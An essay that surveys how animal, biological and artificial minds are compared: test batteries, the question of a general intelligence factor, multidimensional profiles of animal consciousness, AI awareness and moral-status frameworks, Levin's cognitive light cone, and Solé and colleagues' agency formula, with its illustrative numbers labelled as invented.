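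Macphail made one large exception, for humans, whose superiority he attributed to language. He may be right, but comparisons between humans and animals deserve the same suspicion as comparisons between animals. Even when the animals' scores are accurate, Buckner's anthropofabulation can distort the comparison. This happens when researchers assume that humans solve a task by careful, conscious reasoning, and then mark down an animal for using a simpler process. They may never have checked that humans reason that way, and people often invent respectable explanations for what they did automatically.

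Leavens and colleagues give the example of a study by Daniel Povinelli and colleagues in which chimpanzees responded to where a person was looking in a condition where three-year-old children did not. The researchers took this success as a sign that the chimpanzees lacked a high-level understanding of attention, because an animal with that understanding should have ignored the cue. Thomas and colleagues later found that human adults responded like the chimpanzees, so by the original reasoning human adults would also lack a high-level understanding of attention.

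The remedy is to test humans under the same conditions before deciding what an animal's performance means. Some differences will remain, since human adults write novels and prove theorems. Buckner's point applies mainly to simple tests, where researchers may assume how humans think instead of collecting data on them.

### Whether animals have general intelligence

If abilities were correlated across species, most sensible sets of tests would rank the species similarly, so the choice of tasks would matter much less. In humans, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor called *g*. Researchers have looked for a similar factor in animals, both by comparing individuals of one species and by comparing species.

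There is some evidence for general cognitive factors within species. Researchers have reported them in mice, and *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports one in pigeons. But the same paper points out that most such studies use few animals, and often very similar ones, such as male laboratory mice. Researchers who catch wild birds for testing may get mainly the bold ones.

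A general factor can also seem stronger than it is when the tests are only weakly correlated. Suppose each of five tests correlates with every other at 0.2. The largest factor will then account for (1 + 4 × 0.2)/5, or 36%, of the variation in scores, compared with 20% if the tests were unrelated. An animal's score on one test would still be a poor guide to its score on another.

Pika and colleagues describe a reanalysis of children's and chimpanzees' 2007 scores on the Primate Cognition Test Battery. The reanalysis looked for groups of tasks on which the same individuals did well. It found a group of spatial tasks, but it did not support the division into physical and social cognition on which the main conclusion in 2007 rested. That division came from a theory of primate life, which could still be a reasonable way to organise tasks, but the individual differences don't suggest that a mind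 has separate abilities for dealing with objects and with companions.

Some studies reduce the battery to a single number anyway. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)* converted chimpanzees' scores on 13 tasks to a common scale and averaged them. Nine tasks were physical and four were social, so if each counts equally, physical cognition gets more than two thirds of the weight. The scale also sets zero at the average of the chimpanzees tested, so the scores can be used to rank those chimpanzees but not to tell whether chimpanzees do better than ravens.

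Even a strong general factor within every species wouldn't show that one exists across species. Sick pigeons might do worse than healthy pigeons on every test, and sick rats worse than healthy rats, even if pigeons did better than rats on average on one test and worse on another.

The best evidence for a general factor across species comes from primates. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues counted published reports of behaviours such as tool use, innovation and social learning in 62 primate species. Species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many of the others, and a single factor accounted for about 65% of the variation. Counting reported behaviour avoids some of the problems of using a battery of standard tests. But human observers may be more likely to notice and publish clever behaviour in species they already consider clever.

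Schmitt and colleagues, by contrast, found no rise in general intelligence from monkeys to apes. Another large study compared self-control in 36 species. In one of its tasks, an animal has to go round to the open end of a transparent cylinder to get food instead of bumping into the side. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues, 2017) recounts that species with larger brains did better and great apes did best. Three species of the crow family, with far smaller brains, later performed about as well as the apes. Kabadayi and colleagues also ask whether the cylinder is simply a bad test of self-control in parrots, which is a reasonable question about any test on which one group of clever birds does well and another doesn't.

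The evidence seems to favour a modest general factor within some species and perhaps a stronger one among primates, but it doesn't yet support a single scale for species as different as parrots and humans. Pika and colleagues interpret the ravens' similar physical and social scores as a sign of general intelligence, but two separate abilities could also produce similar averages on the two kinds of task.

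### Testing species fairly

The same cup or stick can make very different demands on a beak, a hand and a trunk, so giving every species an identical test isn't enough. Researchers also can't match every condition. They won't raise children in an ape sanctuary, for example, and there are good ethical reasons not to raise apes as children. It is more practical to change one suspected cause at a time and see whether the result changes.

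*Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (Kalan and Tennie, 2026) describes how this has worked for one disputed ability, copying another individual's actions. Ammie Kalan studies wild apes and Claudio Tennie studies captive ones, and researchers in these two groups have long criticised each other's methods. Critics had said that apes failed to copy because the demonstrators were human, so researchers trained apes as demonstrators, and the apes watching still didn't copy. Children still copied when they were tested from behind bars. Apes from zoos and sanctuaries gave similar results, so one group's unhappy past couldn't explain the failure to copy either.

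These results make it much more likely that children and untrained apes really differ in copying. But apes can learn to imitate with training, and brain scans show structural changes that match their improvement. So the difference may lie in what apes do spontaneously rather than what they can do. Herrmann and colleagues similarly explained in 2008 that apes often prefer to solve a problem in their own way. The battery's social learning score of 10% doesn't distinguish this preference from an inability to copy.

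Upbringing is harder to deal with, because no group of apes provides a neutral standard. Captive apes may have lost their mothers or lived in bare cages, but hunting and disease also orphan wild apes, and many wild apes live close to people. Contact with humans seems to improve some skills and may weaken others. Kalan and Tennie advise against treating the scores of traumatised or deprived apes as the upper limit of what apes can do. They would put most trust in a difference that separates most wild apes from most captive ones and is larger than the differences within either group.

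Close relatives are easier to compare. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested Sumatran and Bornean orangutans kept in similar zoo conditions and found that the Sumatrans solved problems better. This design removes many of the confounds in comparisons of apes with children, but it can't be used to compare a raven with an ape.

Larger samples would also help, since one unusual animal can change the result when there are only eight. In 2025 Alessandroni, Altschul and colleagues discussed the prospects for "big team" comparative cognition, in which many laboratories pool their animals and expertise. Pooling also lets researchers check whether a result holds with different keepers, buildings and countries. Pooling can't correct a task that suits one species better than another, because every laboratory would repeat the same mistake.

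To compare species, researchers need several tasks for each ability, and they need to look at errors as well as scores. Pika and colleagues cite a proposal along these lines by Völter and colleagues. Suppose two species both find a hidden reward 60% of the time, but one goes wrong when there are more cups and the other when the cups move further. Their scores would be the same even though they remember in different ways.

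Herrmann and colleagues say that they chose social skills that young children need to take part in human culture, and then looked for those skills in apes. That was sensible for a study of human evolution, but it gives children an advantage that would remain even if the testers or cages were changed. Researchers could also base tests on the life of another species, such as the raven. Children and chimpanzees might then have to hide food in dozens of places, recover it months later, and remember which rivals had been watching.

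## Profiles of animal consciousness

A test battery records what an animal can do, but not whether it experiences anything while doing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, researchers on animal cognition tended to avoid that question for much of the twentieth century. By 2012, scientific opinion had shifted far enough for the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness to state that all mammals and birds, and many other creatures such as octopuses, have nervous systems complex enough to support conscious experience.

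Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, ask how conscious experience differs between species. They call a being conscious if it has subjective experiences of the world and its own body. They think it would be a mistake to rank birds, fish, octopuses and bees on a single scale, as doctors have long ranked patients' states from coma to full wakefulness, and that the question of whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense". They propose five dimensions of consciousness, whereas Shanahan's map had one axis for it.

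### Five dimensions and their tests

Perceptual richness is the level of detail in conscious perception. Each sense needs its own score, because elephants, for example, probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans but less detailed vision. Animals may also perceive things unconsciously, as people with blindsight do. These people say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but they can still use information about objects there. Monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex also report that no stimulus is present, yet use information about it when they have to choose. This suggests that healthy monkeys see such stimuli consciously, but it doesn't show how rich their vision is.

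Evaluative richness is about experiencing things as good or bad. In one experiment, rats could reach a sugar solution only by entering a cold chamber, and they tolerated lower temperatures for sweeter solutions. They seem to weigh taste against cold in a "common currency". Combining information from different senses in this way is often linked to consciousness but may not require it. Iguanas and hermit crabs make similar trade-offs. Scoring species on evaluative richness would require comparing how sophisticated their trade-offs are, which nobody had done.

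Unity is the degree to which an animal has a single perspective at any one time. When surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the human brain, patients may name what appears on their right while their left hand draws what appears on their left. Birds have no corpus callosum, so researchers trained pigeons using one eye and tested them using the other. Learning transferred between the eyes for the lower front part of the visual field, which guides pecking, but in nearly all the birds it did not transfer for the upper and side parts. This may mean that a pigeon's experience is partly divided, or only that some learning stays in one half of its brain.

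Temporality covers both the flow of experience from moment to moment and the ability to relive the past or imagine the future. In one study, scrub-jays learned that one room always offered breakfast and another never did. When they had food to store, they put it in the room without breakfast, as if planning for the next morning. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (Veit, Browning and colleagues, 2025) notes that the result did not replicate in Canada jays.

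They also describe a stricter test, run by researchers who disagree about whether only humans can imagine the future. New Caledonian crows saw one of three devices, chose a tool five minutes later in another compartment, and returned to the device ten minutes after that. The stick had always been the right choice in training, but when the crows saw a device that needed a different tool in the test, they chose correctly. This is good evidence of planning, but it doesn't show that the crows consciously pictured the future.

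Selfhood has three grades. An animal may distinguish events in its body from events outside, be aware of its body as a lasting object, or be aware of itself as the subject of its experiences. The mirror test is meant to test for the second grade. In a 2019 study, cleaner wrasse with a coloured mark on the throat scraped their throats much more often when they had a mirror than when they didn't. Fish with transparent marks also scraped less. Either cleaner wrasse are aware of their bodies as lasting objects, or passing the test requires less than people assumed. Veit and colleagues point out that an animal could pass by learning to guide its movements with a mirror.

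### Three conjectural profiles

Birch and colleagues profile elephants, corvids (the crow family) and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) on a scale from 0 to 5. They call these profiles "conjectures based on current evidence" and say that numerical measures of all five dimensions are not yet possible. The evidence matters more than the scores, and they review it in more detail for corvids and cephalopods than for elephants.

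| Dimension | Elephants | Corvids | Cephalopods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | Probably very rich smell, less detailed vision | Colour and ultraviolet vision; keen hearing | Colour-blind, but sensitive to polarised light; suckers that may taste by touch |
| Evaluative richness | Not discussed separately | Play; ravens become pessimistic after seeing another raven in a bad mood | Octopuses play with bottles; octopuses and squid have nerve cells that detect harm |
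| Unity | Probably high, as in other mammals | Each eye favours different cues in memory tasks | Octopus arms act partly on their own; cuttlefish combine both eyes when hunting |
| Temporality | Not discussed separately | Jays remember what they stored, where and when | Cuttlefish eat less crab if they expect shrimp later |
| Selfhood | Asian elephants have reportedly passed the mirror test | Magpies have passed the mirror test | No compelling evidence of self-recognition |

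The diagram has separate axes for vision and touch but none for smell. An elephant's profile therefore leaves out the sense in which elephants most clearly outdo humans, although the framework could include it.

Birch and colleagues admit that their dimensions may be too coarse, one of three difficulties they raise. Richness of vision, for example, combines how much an animal sees at once, how small a difference it notices, and how well it sorts what it sees into categories. A species that is ahead on all three abilities has richer vision overall. But if species often lead on one and trail on another, the researchers would compare the three separately.

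The dimensions must also be distinct, though they may be correlated. Temporality and selfhood count as distinct because we can imagine an animal whose experience flows smoothly but which has no awareness of itself, or the reverse.

Finally, the dimensions should allow informative comparisons between species. Birch and colleagues hope for a standard battery of tests that would rank species on each dimension. It would have the same problems as the Primate Cognition Test Battery, and researchers would also have to show that the abilities it tests involve consciousness.

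Veit (2023), in *Phenomenological complexity*, argues that all five dimensions can in principle be measured separately. When Veit and colleagues reviewed the corvid evidence two years later, they found it difficult to assign precise values, and they described each dimension instead of scoring it. For trade-offs like the rats', they had only one field study, in which less dominant species were more willing to leave cover and approach a carcass.

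The review's boldest conclusion is that corvids stand out in temporal richness, even compared with humans. Some small songbirds can see flicker in a light that flashes about 130 times a second, against about 60 for humans, and ravens look at objects for about half as long as people do before choosing one. But it isn't obvious that this should raise a score for temporality, which is supposed to measure how well moments join together. A bird that sees separate flashes where we see a steady light is dividing time more finely. On memory, the review suggests that birds' experience may be more limited than mammals', because the avian hippocampus seems to receive less input from other high-level brain areas.

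### Ten dimensions and two questions

Dung and Newen (2023), in *Profiles of animal consciousness*, separate the "distribution question" of which animals are conscious from the "quality question" of what their experience is like. They do so because some proposed tests show that an animal is conscious but reveal little about what its experience is like, while others, such as learning to tell very similar stimuli apart, suggest rich perception only if we already know that the animal perceives consciously.

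Dung and Newen also expand the list to ten dimensions. Three of the new ones are evaluative intensity (how strongly something feels good or bad), the sense of controlling one's actions, and the sense that one's body is one's own. They split unity into two dimensions, one for the perceived world and one for the self, each covering both a single moment and longer periods. The last three are complex reasoning, learning and abstraction, which they consider typical of conscious minds, though the processes themselves may be unconscious.

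"Profiles of Animal Consciousness" divides the evidence for which animals are conscious into strong and weak indicators. Clear evidence of one strong indicator, such as a sense of owning one's body, counts as strong evidence of consciousness, and clear evidence of several counts as compelling. Weak indicators, such as flexible learning, matter mainly when an animal shows many of them. The framework isn't designed to prove that consciousness is absent, so an animal that shows no indicators may still be conscious.

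Each score for the quality question runs from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). Dung and Newen set their scores after reviewing the literature. They say no formula can replace expert judgement, because the weight of each test depends on the species and the studies.

| Dimension | Primates | Rodents |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluative richness | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluative intensity | 0 | 0 |
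| Unity of the world at one time | 3 | 2 |
| Unity of the world across time | 3 | 2 |
| Unity of the self at one time | 3 | 0 |
| Unity of the self across time | 3 | 2 |
| Sense of agency | 3 | 2 |
| Sense of body ownership | 2 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 3 | 2 |
| Learning | 3 | 2 |
| Abstraction | 3 | 3 |

Primates score higher than rodents on seven rows and tie with them on five, so primates dominate rodents. Dung and Newen conclude that, if this result survives further research, primates have a "higher level" of consciousness in a meaningful sense. This brings back part of the ladder that Birch and colleagues wanted to replace, though only for pairs of species in which one dominates the other.

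The scoring makes dominance by primates almost inevitable, much as capping scores at the human level would. Primates have the maximum score on ten rows, so no other animal can score higher there. Every species gets 0 for intensity because nobody can yet compare it across species. Body ownership is therefore the only row on which another animal could score higher than primates.

Missing research also counts against a species, since the default score is 0. Rodents, for example, get 0 for unity of the self at one time partly because the reviewers knew of no relevant evidence of bodily awareness. Dung and Newen chose this default to avoid attributing consciousness too readily, and they expect scores to rise as evidence accumulates. But a well-studied animal will tend to look more conscious than a neglected one, and researchers have studied primates intensively, partly because they resemble us.

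Finer dimensions could break humans' dominance in these profiles. Golden-mantled ground squirrels have a flicker threshold of 120 flashes a second, twice the human figure, but a general score for unity across time hides this difference. Dung and Newen note that dogs would probably beat humans on smell if each sense had its own dimension. They allow finer dimensions for comparing particular species, but keep the ten dimensions for general use.

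### Whether more is better

Three of Birch and colleagues' five dimensions have typical human experience at or near the top. They describe it as highly unified and highly integrated across time, and humans have the most sophisticated grade of selfhood. A reader could easily take every move away from the human end as a loss, although neither framework treats animals with higher scores as better off or more valuable.

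In *Dimensions of animal wellbeing*, Dung (2023) examines which dimensions increase an animal's capacity for wellbeing, meaning the range between how badly and how well its life can go. He finds no specific reason why a unified experience should feel better or worse than a divided one. Very low unity might increase the capacity. If an octopus had several streams of experience, each with as wide a range as a unified animal's, their combined range would be wider. A moderate loss of unity would not have this effect, so no simple rule connects how unified an animal's experience is to its capacity for wellbeing.

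A divided mind might also be useful. Veit and colleagues suggest that a bird could look for food with one eye while watching for predators with the other. Human attention seems to require a single focus, which would be a disadvantage in that situation.

Dung also finds the value of selfhood unclear. Pain might feel worse to an animal that recognises it as its own. But agony would still be bad for an animal with no awareness of itself, so selfhood can't be necessary for suffering to matter. He considers the intensity of feelings most important, but Birch and colleagues have no separate dimension for it.

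Humans don't come first on every measure that Dung considers relevant. Their flicker threshold of 60 flashes a second is only average, compared with 87 for chickens and 145 for tsetse flies. If the number of experienced moments rose in proportion to this threshold, a tsetse fly would have about 2.4 times as many per second as a human. Dung treats the threshold only as fallible evidence about the speed of experience, and an animal's eyes could respond quickly even if its experience is slow.

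### What an octopus might need

An octopus's arms work partly independently of its brain, and Birch and colleagues raise the possibility that it has two or even nine conscious perspectives. If so, an octopus with nine perspectives that share most of their information might get the same score for unity as a pigeon with two that share very little. To tell them apart, we would need one dimension for the number of perspectives and another for how much information they share.

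The first number is normally one in humans, so researchers who start from human experience have little reason to make it a dimension. Unity itself became an obvious subject for study only because of patients with divided brains. Both frameworks could add the new dimension once someone had proposed it, since Birch and colleagues welcome finer divisions and Dung and Newen expect to revise their list.

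Dung and Newen deliberately started from human consciousness, and each of their ten dimensions corresponds to a feature of it. They accept that this leaves a "residual anthropocentrism", which may be unavoidable. But as with lists of abilities, a search that starts from humans may miss features of consciousness that humans lack, and then no evidence would prompt researchers to revise the dimensions.

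### Whether human indicators transfer

Most tests of animal consciousness depend on a link, first found in humans, between awareness and some ability. In trace conditioning, for example, a tone sounds and, after a short gap, a puff of air hits the eye. Early experiments suggested that people learn the connection only if they are aware of both events and the gap between them, so an animal that learns it may be conscious too. But according to Dung and Newen, later evidence suggests that people can connect events across a gap without awareness, though they need it to learn the gap's exact length.

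If researchers can misread the link between consciousness and behaviour in humans, they should be even more careful about assuming one in an octopus. Dung and Newen identify three weaknesses in relying only on tests validated in humans. First, it is hard to show that consciousness causes a behaviour rather than just accompanying it. Second, the tests miss signs of consciousness that humans don't share. Third, an animal that passes may have a very different experience from a human who does the same thing.

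Their alternative, "species-sensitive" validation, is to accept weaker evidence and look for signs suited to the animal. They count memory for what happened, where and when as one such sign, although no human experiment shows that it requires consciousness. They include it because people's memories of events are typically conscious, and because the brain systems involved overlap with those for imagining the future. This gives animals more ways to show that they are conscious, but the reasons for accepting these signs still come mainly from research on humans.

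Brain recordings offer some support for using the same kind of indicator of consciousness in crows and primates. Researchers trained two carrion crows to report whether they had seen a very faint stimulus, and recorded from neurons in the nidopallium, a part of the crow brain. An early burst of activity was related to unconscious detection, and a later one to conscious perception. Neurons in the primate cortex show a similar pattern, even though crow and primate brains have very different structures.

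The best reason to start from humans is that only they can say what they experience. Without verbal reports, nobody would have known that people with blindsight lack visual experience of objects they can respond to, and researchers would not have known to look for the same condition in monkeys. Birch and colleagues add that anyone who thinks science can't study consciousness without verbal reports should also think it can't study consciousness in infants and minimally conscious patients.

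This justifies using humans to find the first indicators. Researchers could go further by starting with an indicator validated in humans and seeing which other behaviours accompany it in octopuses. Some of these behaviours might have no human equivalent. They could then serve as new indicators, although this would still depend on the original indicator being valid in octopuses.

### Profiles for AI

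Dung and Newen say their framework can't be transferred directly to machines. A monkey and a human share a body plan and much of their evolutionary history, so similar behaviour probably has similar causes. The same reasoning is much weaker for a computer. For example, Dung and Newen treat waiting for a larger reward as a sign of a sense of agency in animals, but a programmer can make a computer do it with a few lines of code. They recommend precautions for machines that satisfy many indicators strongly, in case some such machines are conscious.

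Large language models also weaken the defence based on verbal report. They learned to describe feelings from human writing, so they might produce the same descriptions whether or not they felt anything. Asking a model about its experience therefore can't provide the same evidence as asking a person.

Meertens and colleagues set consciousness aside and profile awareness instead. They borrow the idea of a profile from Birch and colleagues, Dung and Newen, and a 2025 proposal by Evers and colleagues, and suggest five provisional dimensions: awareness of space, of time, of the system's own physical state, of its own processing, and of the actions open to it. These dimensions suit robots better than chatbots, and Meertens and colleagues say social or cultural awareness might matter more for language models.

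They also report a test of different levels of awareness in a swarm of warehouse robots. The robots had data on either which quarter of the area a box was in or its exact location, and could either only detect a fault or also diagnose it. The swarm was not most efficient when it had the higher level of both. An engineer can use such a result to decide which abilities to include, whether or not a robot feels anything.

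However, an awareness profile can't show whether a system can suffer. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) proposes five dimensions for that purpose, each tied to theories of consciousness and to a moral concern. They include phenomenal consciousness, meaning whether there is "something it is like" to be the system, and affective valence, its capacity for suffering and flourishing. Valence requires at least minimal consciousness, so a system with no experience must score zero on both.

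*When Should We Protect AI?* compares its framework to a thermometer, with one scale for every substance but different probes. The probe might be a search for feedback loops in a neural network, or an inspection of the list of goals in a program that reasons with symbols. People can check two thermometers against each other by putting both in melting ice, but no AI system is known to be conscious to a specific degree, so there is no similar way to check that a score means the same thing for different kinds of system.

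## Axes taken from biology: placing cells, swarms and machines together

Dung and Newen began with human consciousness and accepted that some human-centredness would remain. Pamela Lyon, who studies cognition in bacteria and other simple organisms, prefers a "biogenic" approach, which starts from the biology of all living things and works up to humans. *The biogenic approach to cognition* (Lyon 2006) contrasts this with the "anthropogenic" approach, which takes human cognition as the model and generalises from it.

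Lyon and Opie (2007) take a biogenic approach, asking what organisms do that might require cognition. A starving bacterium, for example, may be able to turn itself into a spore and wait indefinitely for better conditions. Becoming a spore uses a lot of energy, and in some cases the cell can't turn back halfway through, so Lyon describes it as a calculated risk about the future.

In *The Human Stain*, Lyon and Keijzer compare the use of humans as the starting point for studying cognition to the dyes biologists use to colour particular structures in a sample. A few features of cognition stand out, and researchers can easily overlook the rest.

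Lyon thinks the biogenic approach is better for building a general theory because the facts of biology constrain it more. Organisms have to keep rebuilding themselves or die, so a biologist can ask how any ability helps them do that. But her aim was a theory of cognition as a natural phenomenon, and a chatbot doesn't have to rebuild itself, so applying axes from biology to machines goes beyond her argument.

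### The reach of a mind's goals

The biologist Michael Levin compares agents by the size of the goals they can pursue. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), he uses "goal" in an engineer's sense, to mean a state that a system acts to reach or restore, whether or not it is aware of doing so. He plots time on the vertical axis, with the present in the middle, and all three dimensions of space on the horizontal axis. An agent's "cognitive light cone" is the region on this diagram containing everything that the agent can measure and tries to influence. Levin borrowed the name from physics diagrams that show which events can affect one another.

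Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, add cells and honeybees to Levin's original examples.

| Agent | Reach in space | Reach in time |
|---|---|---|
| Single cell | About its own size | Minutes |
| Tick | Its immediate surroundings | Very little memory or anticipation |
| Honeybee | Fairly large, for navigation | Limited |
| Dog | Its neighbourhood | Good memory, but little planning |
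| Human | Sometimes the whole planet | About a century of memory; plans for decades ahead or longer |

A dog's cone encloses a tick's, so the dog ranks above the tick. Other pairs are harder to rank. A bee flies a long way but seems to have a short time horizon, whereas another animal might never leave one garden but store food for the winter, so neither cone would enclose the other. Pezzulo and Levin also add dimensions missing from the original diagram, such as how many ways an agent has to reach its goals, and say that an agent can be strong on one dimension and weak on another.

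The definition of the cone has changed as well. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, uses the cone to mark the limits of what an agent can care about, including things the agent can't sense or affect. Under this definition, a person who cares about people living a thousand years from now has a very long cone. Under the 2019 definition, the cone extends that far only if the person can influence those people's lives.

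Doctor and colleagues consider it an advantage that the cone doesn't depend on what an agent is made of. But to draw a cone for an AI system, we have to decide which goals count as its own. Suppose a city asks a language model to plan its flood defences for the next hundred years. The model's cone covers a city and a century if this goal counts as the model's, but might be smaller than a tick's if the goal belongs only to the city. Pezzulo and Levin emphasise that organisms set their own goals while people supply goals to artificial systems, but this distinction doesn't determine how to draw the cone of a system that pursues a supplied goal effectively.

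Levin calls his scheme "semi-quantitative" and says it needs much more work before researchers can readily apply it to animal behaviour or AI. Humans still rank first among known agents in this scheme, because they plan unusually far ahead and over unusually long distances. But Levin sets no upper limit on the cone's size and expects engineers eventually to build agents with larger cones than ours.

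### Three cognition spaces

Solé and colleagues, including Levin, use several separate axes. Their morphospace of mostly brainless systems is one of three they published in January 2026.

| Space | Axes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Basal (mostly without neurons) | Spatial, computational and developmental complexity | Bacteria, slime moulds, organoids, and "xenobots" built from frog cells |
| Neural (animals and artificial agents) | Agency, interaction between agents, computational complexity | Ant colonies, fish schools, humans, robots |
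| Human–AI pairs | The AI's cognitive complexity, human control, depth of exchange | People using a robot vacuum cleaner, a language model or a brain implant |

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a giant single cell that grows as a network of tubes. When researchers put it in a maze with food, it connects the food by short paths. Solé and colleagues describe this with a formula in which the energy used to send fluid through a tube is proportional to the tube's length times the square of the flow, divided by how easily the tube conducts. If two routes have lengths 1 and 2 and conduct equally well, the arrangement that uses the least energy sends two thirds of the flow along the short route. The mould reinforces tubes that carry more flow, so it can come to rely increasingly on the short route without representing the length of either.

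Solé and colleagues call the mould and maze together a hybrid system. The walls contain no information about the best path, but they restrict the mould's growth so that efficient patterns tend to last. So a position in the space can belong to an organism together with its surroundings. Xenobots have even less definite boundaries, because Solé and colleagues also count the scientists, design software and laboratory robots that produce them as part of the system.

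Ant colonies belong to the neural space. Each ant has fairly low cognitive complexity, but ants interact intensively and use their surroundings to coordinate, so control is spread across the colony. Honeybee colonies, in which individual bees contribute more learning and memory, are further along the agency axis, and humans are at the high end.

Artificial systems cluster where computational complexity is high and agency is low. Robot swarms can coordinate as ants do, by following local rules and leaving signals for one another, but Solé and colleagues still give them low agency because people set their objectives. The space also contains mixed groups. In one experiment, robots imitated insects' signals well enough that the insects treated them as companions, and the robots could sway the group's decisions even when outnumbered.

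Language models appear by name in the third space, which sorts partnerships between humans and AI rather than individual minds. Solé and colleagues divide these into three classes:

- In instrumental hybrids, a person controls a simple system, such as a robot vacuum cleaner.
- In cooperative hybrids, a person and a capable AI work together but remain loosely connected, as when someone uses a language model as a collaborator.
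- In integrated hybrids, the connection is so close that the person and the AI share perception, control or decisions.

An integrated hybrid can go wrong if the person loses control of the exchange. Solé and colleagues call the result a "humanbot", and one of their examples is someone who becomes too attached to a chatbot that constantly encourages them.

It isn't clear which axes this third space has. In the text, Solé and colleagues list the AI's cognitive complexity, the degree of human control and the depth of exchange, but in the diagram's caption they replace human control with human cognitive complexity. With the caption's axes, a humanbot and a healthy integrated hybrid could occupy the same point, because they differ mainly in human control and Solé and colleagues say that a humanbot doesn't require low cognitive capacity in the person.

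Solé and colleagues discuss the slime mould, the ant colony and the language model in three separate spaces rather than on one map. The first two spaces share an axis for computational complexity, but positions on it are relative to the other systems in the same diagram, so we can't compare a mould's position in one with an ant colony's in the other.

### What an empty region means

Solé and colleagues suggest that the basal space has gaps because evolution has used only a narrow range of designs, which history, energy requirements and ecology have favoured, and because laboratory methods limit what scientists can build and study. They later say that the gaps in all three spaces reflect "deep constraints and trade-offs".

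Each explanation could be right for some gaps. Engineers should be able to fill a gap that exists only because evolution went another way, but not one that exists because a combination is physically impossible. The diagrams don't show which kind a gap is, and the best evidence comes from trying to fill it. For decades, the human–AI space had almost nothing in the region where a complex AI and a person exchange rich language. Language models filled that region, so the gap was due to the limits of engineering at the time.

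The size of a gap is also hard to interpret when positions are only relative. If five systems rank from first to fifth on some axis, we could draw them at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with no obvious gap, or at 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, with a large one. The "large gap" in agency between machines and organisms could therefore be partly due to how Solé and colleagues spaced the points. Stretching the axis wouldn't change the order, but the order does depend on what they mean by agency.

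### A formula for agency

Solé and colleagues define agency as a system's capacity to regulate its interactions with its environment so that it continues to exist as an organised entity. They also give a mathematical version, which has three parts:

1. A viability function, *V*(*x*, *E*), measures how far a system in state *x* and environment *E* is from a terminal point, such as running out of energy or suffering irreversible damage. Higher values are safer.
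2. A policy, *π*, gives the probability of each action in each situation. The expected viability over a period of length *T* is *J*(*π*) = E[∫ *V*(*x*(*t*), *E*(*t*)) d*t*], where the integral runs from 0 to *T* and E[ ] means the average over what could happen under that policy.
3. Agency is 𝒜 = |∂*J*/∂*π*|, the amount by which expected viability changes when the policy changes slightly.

A system therefore has high agency if its continued existence depends strongly on what it does. Solé and colleagues don't calculate any values, so the numbers below are invented.

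Suppose a bacterium makes a single choice and we follow it for ten hours. With probability *p* it swims towards food and keeps a viability of 1, for a total of 10. Otherwise it swims away, its viability falls steadily from 1 to 0 over four hours, and it dies with a total of 2. Its expected total viability is 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*. This rises by 8 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, so the bacterium's agency is 8.

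Now suppose a program chooses between two commands. With probability *p* it chooses the right one and runs for ten hours, for a total viability of 10. Otherwise it crashes at once, and its viability is 0 until an engineer restores it from a backup six minutes later. Its total is then 9.9. Its expected viability is 9.9 + 0.1*p*, so its agency is only 0.1.

| Case | Total after right choice | Total after wrong choice | Agency |
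|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium with food on one side | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Bacterium with food on every side | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Program with a backup | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Same program without a backup | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The first and third rows match the low position Solé and colleagues give machines. They point out that people can copy, pause, reset or restart an artificial system without intrinsic loss to it, so its mistakes have few lasting consequences. But deleting the backup raises the program's agency from 0.1 to 10, more than the bacterium's, without changing its code. Surrounding the bacterium with food reduces its agency to zero. The formula therefore measures a system's situation at least as much as its mind.

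It also doesn't distinguish good choices from bad ones. The bacterium's agency is 8 whatever the value of *p*, so a bacterium that always swims away from food scores the same as one that always finds it. A device that flips a coin and destroys itself on tails would score 10. One remedy would be to measure how much viability a system gains compared with choosing at random. A bacterium that finds food 90% of the time would then score 3.2, because its expected total is 9.2, against 6 for a random one, and the coin-flipping device would score 0.

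The result also depends on what counts as the same system. If each running copy of the program counts as a separate system, a crash ends that copy for good, and its agency is 10 even with a backup. If we treat a whole population of nearly identical bacteria as the system, one cell's choice hardly affects the population's survival.

Humans don't necessarily have the most agency by this formula. Someone spending ten hours in a safe, heated house will probably survive almost whatever they decide to do, so they could score lower than a starving bacterium, even though the diagram puts humans at the high end of its agency axis.

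### A bias towards living things

An axis based on self-maintenance is less human-centred than one based on exams or conversation, but it favours living things because they all have to keep themselves alive. An AI system scores low partly because people provide its electricity, repairs and backups. Being easy to restore could equally count as a strength. A taxonomy designed around machines might include an axis for how completely a mind can be restored from a backup, and every animal would score close to zero on it.

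A different definition of agency would change the order. If agency meant choosing suitable steps over a long period to reach a goal, including one set by someone else, OpenAI's coding agents would rank well above a bacterium and probably above an ant.

Solé and colleagues made this choice because they regard agency as a property that all living systems share, and because an organism's existence depends on its own activity in a way that a program's usually doesn't. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) helps explain why this difference might matter. It argues that a tendency to stay stable is too loose a test of agency, since flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. A thermostat's purpose comes from its user or designer, whereas a cell continually produces the parts that keep it going, so those parts have a function for the cell itself.

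This is a real difference between cells and most software, and a taxonomy could reasonably include it. The problem is mainly the axis's name. If Solé and colleagues had called it "self-maintenance", nobody would be surprised to find software at the low end, but calling it "agency" might lead readers to conclude that today's AI systems can't do much on their own.

López-Díaz and Gershenson use several conditions instead of a single axis:

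| Condition | Rough meaning |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system regenerates the structures that its own organisation depends on |
| Goal-directedness | It maintains the conditions it needs to survive |
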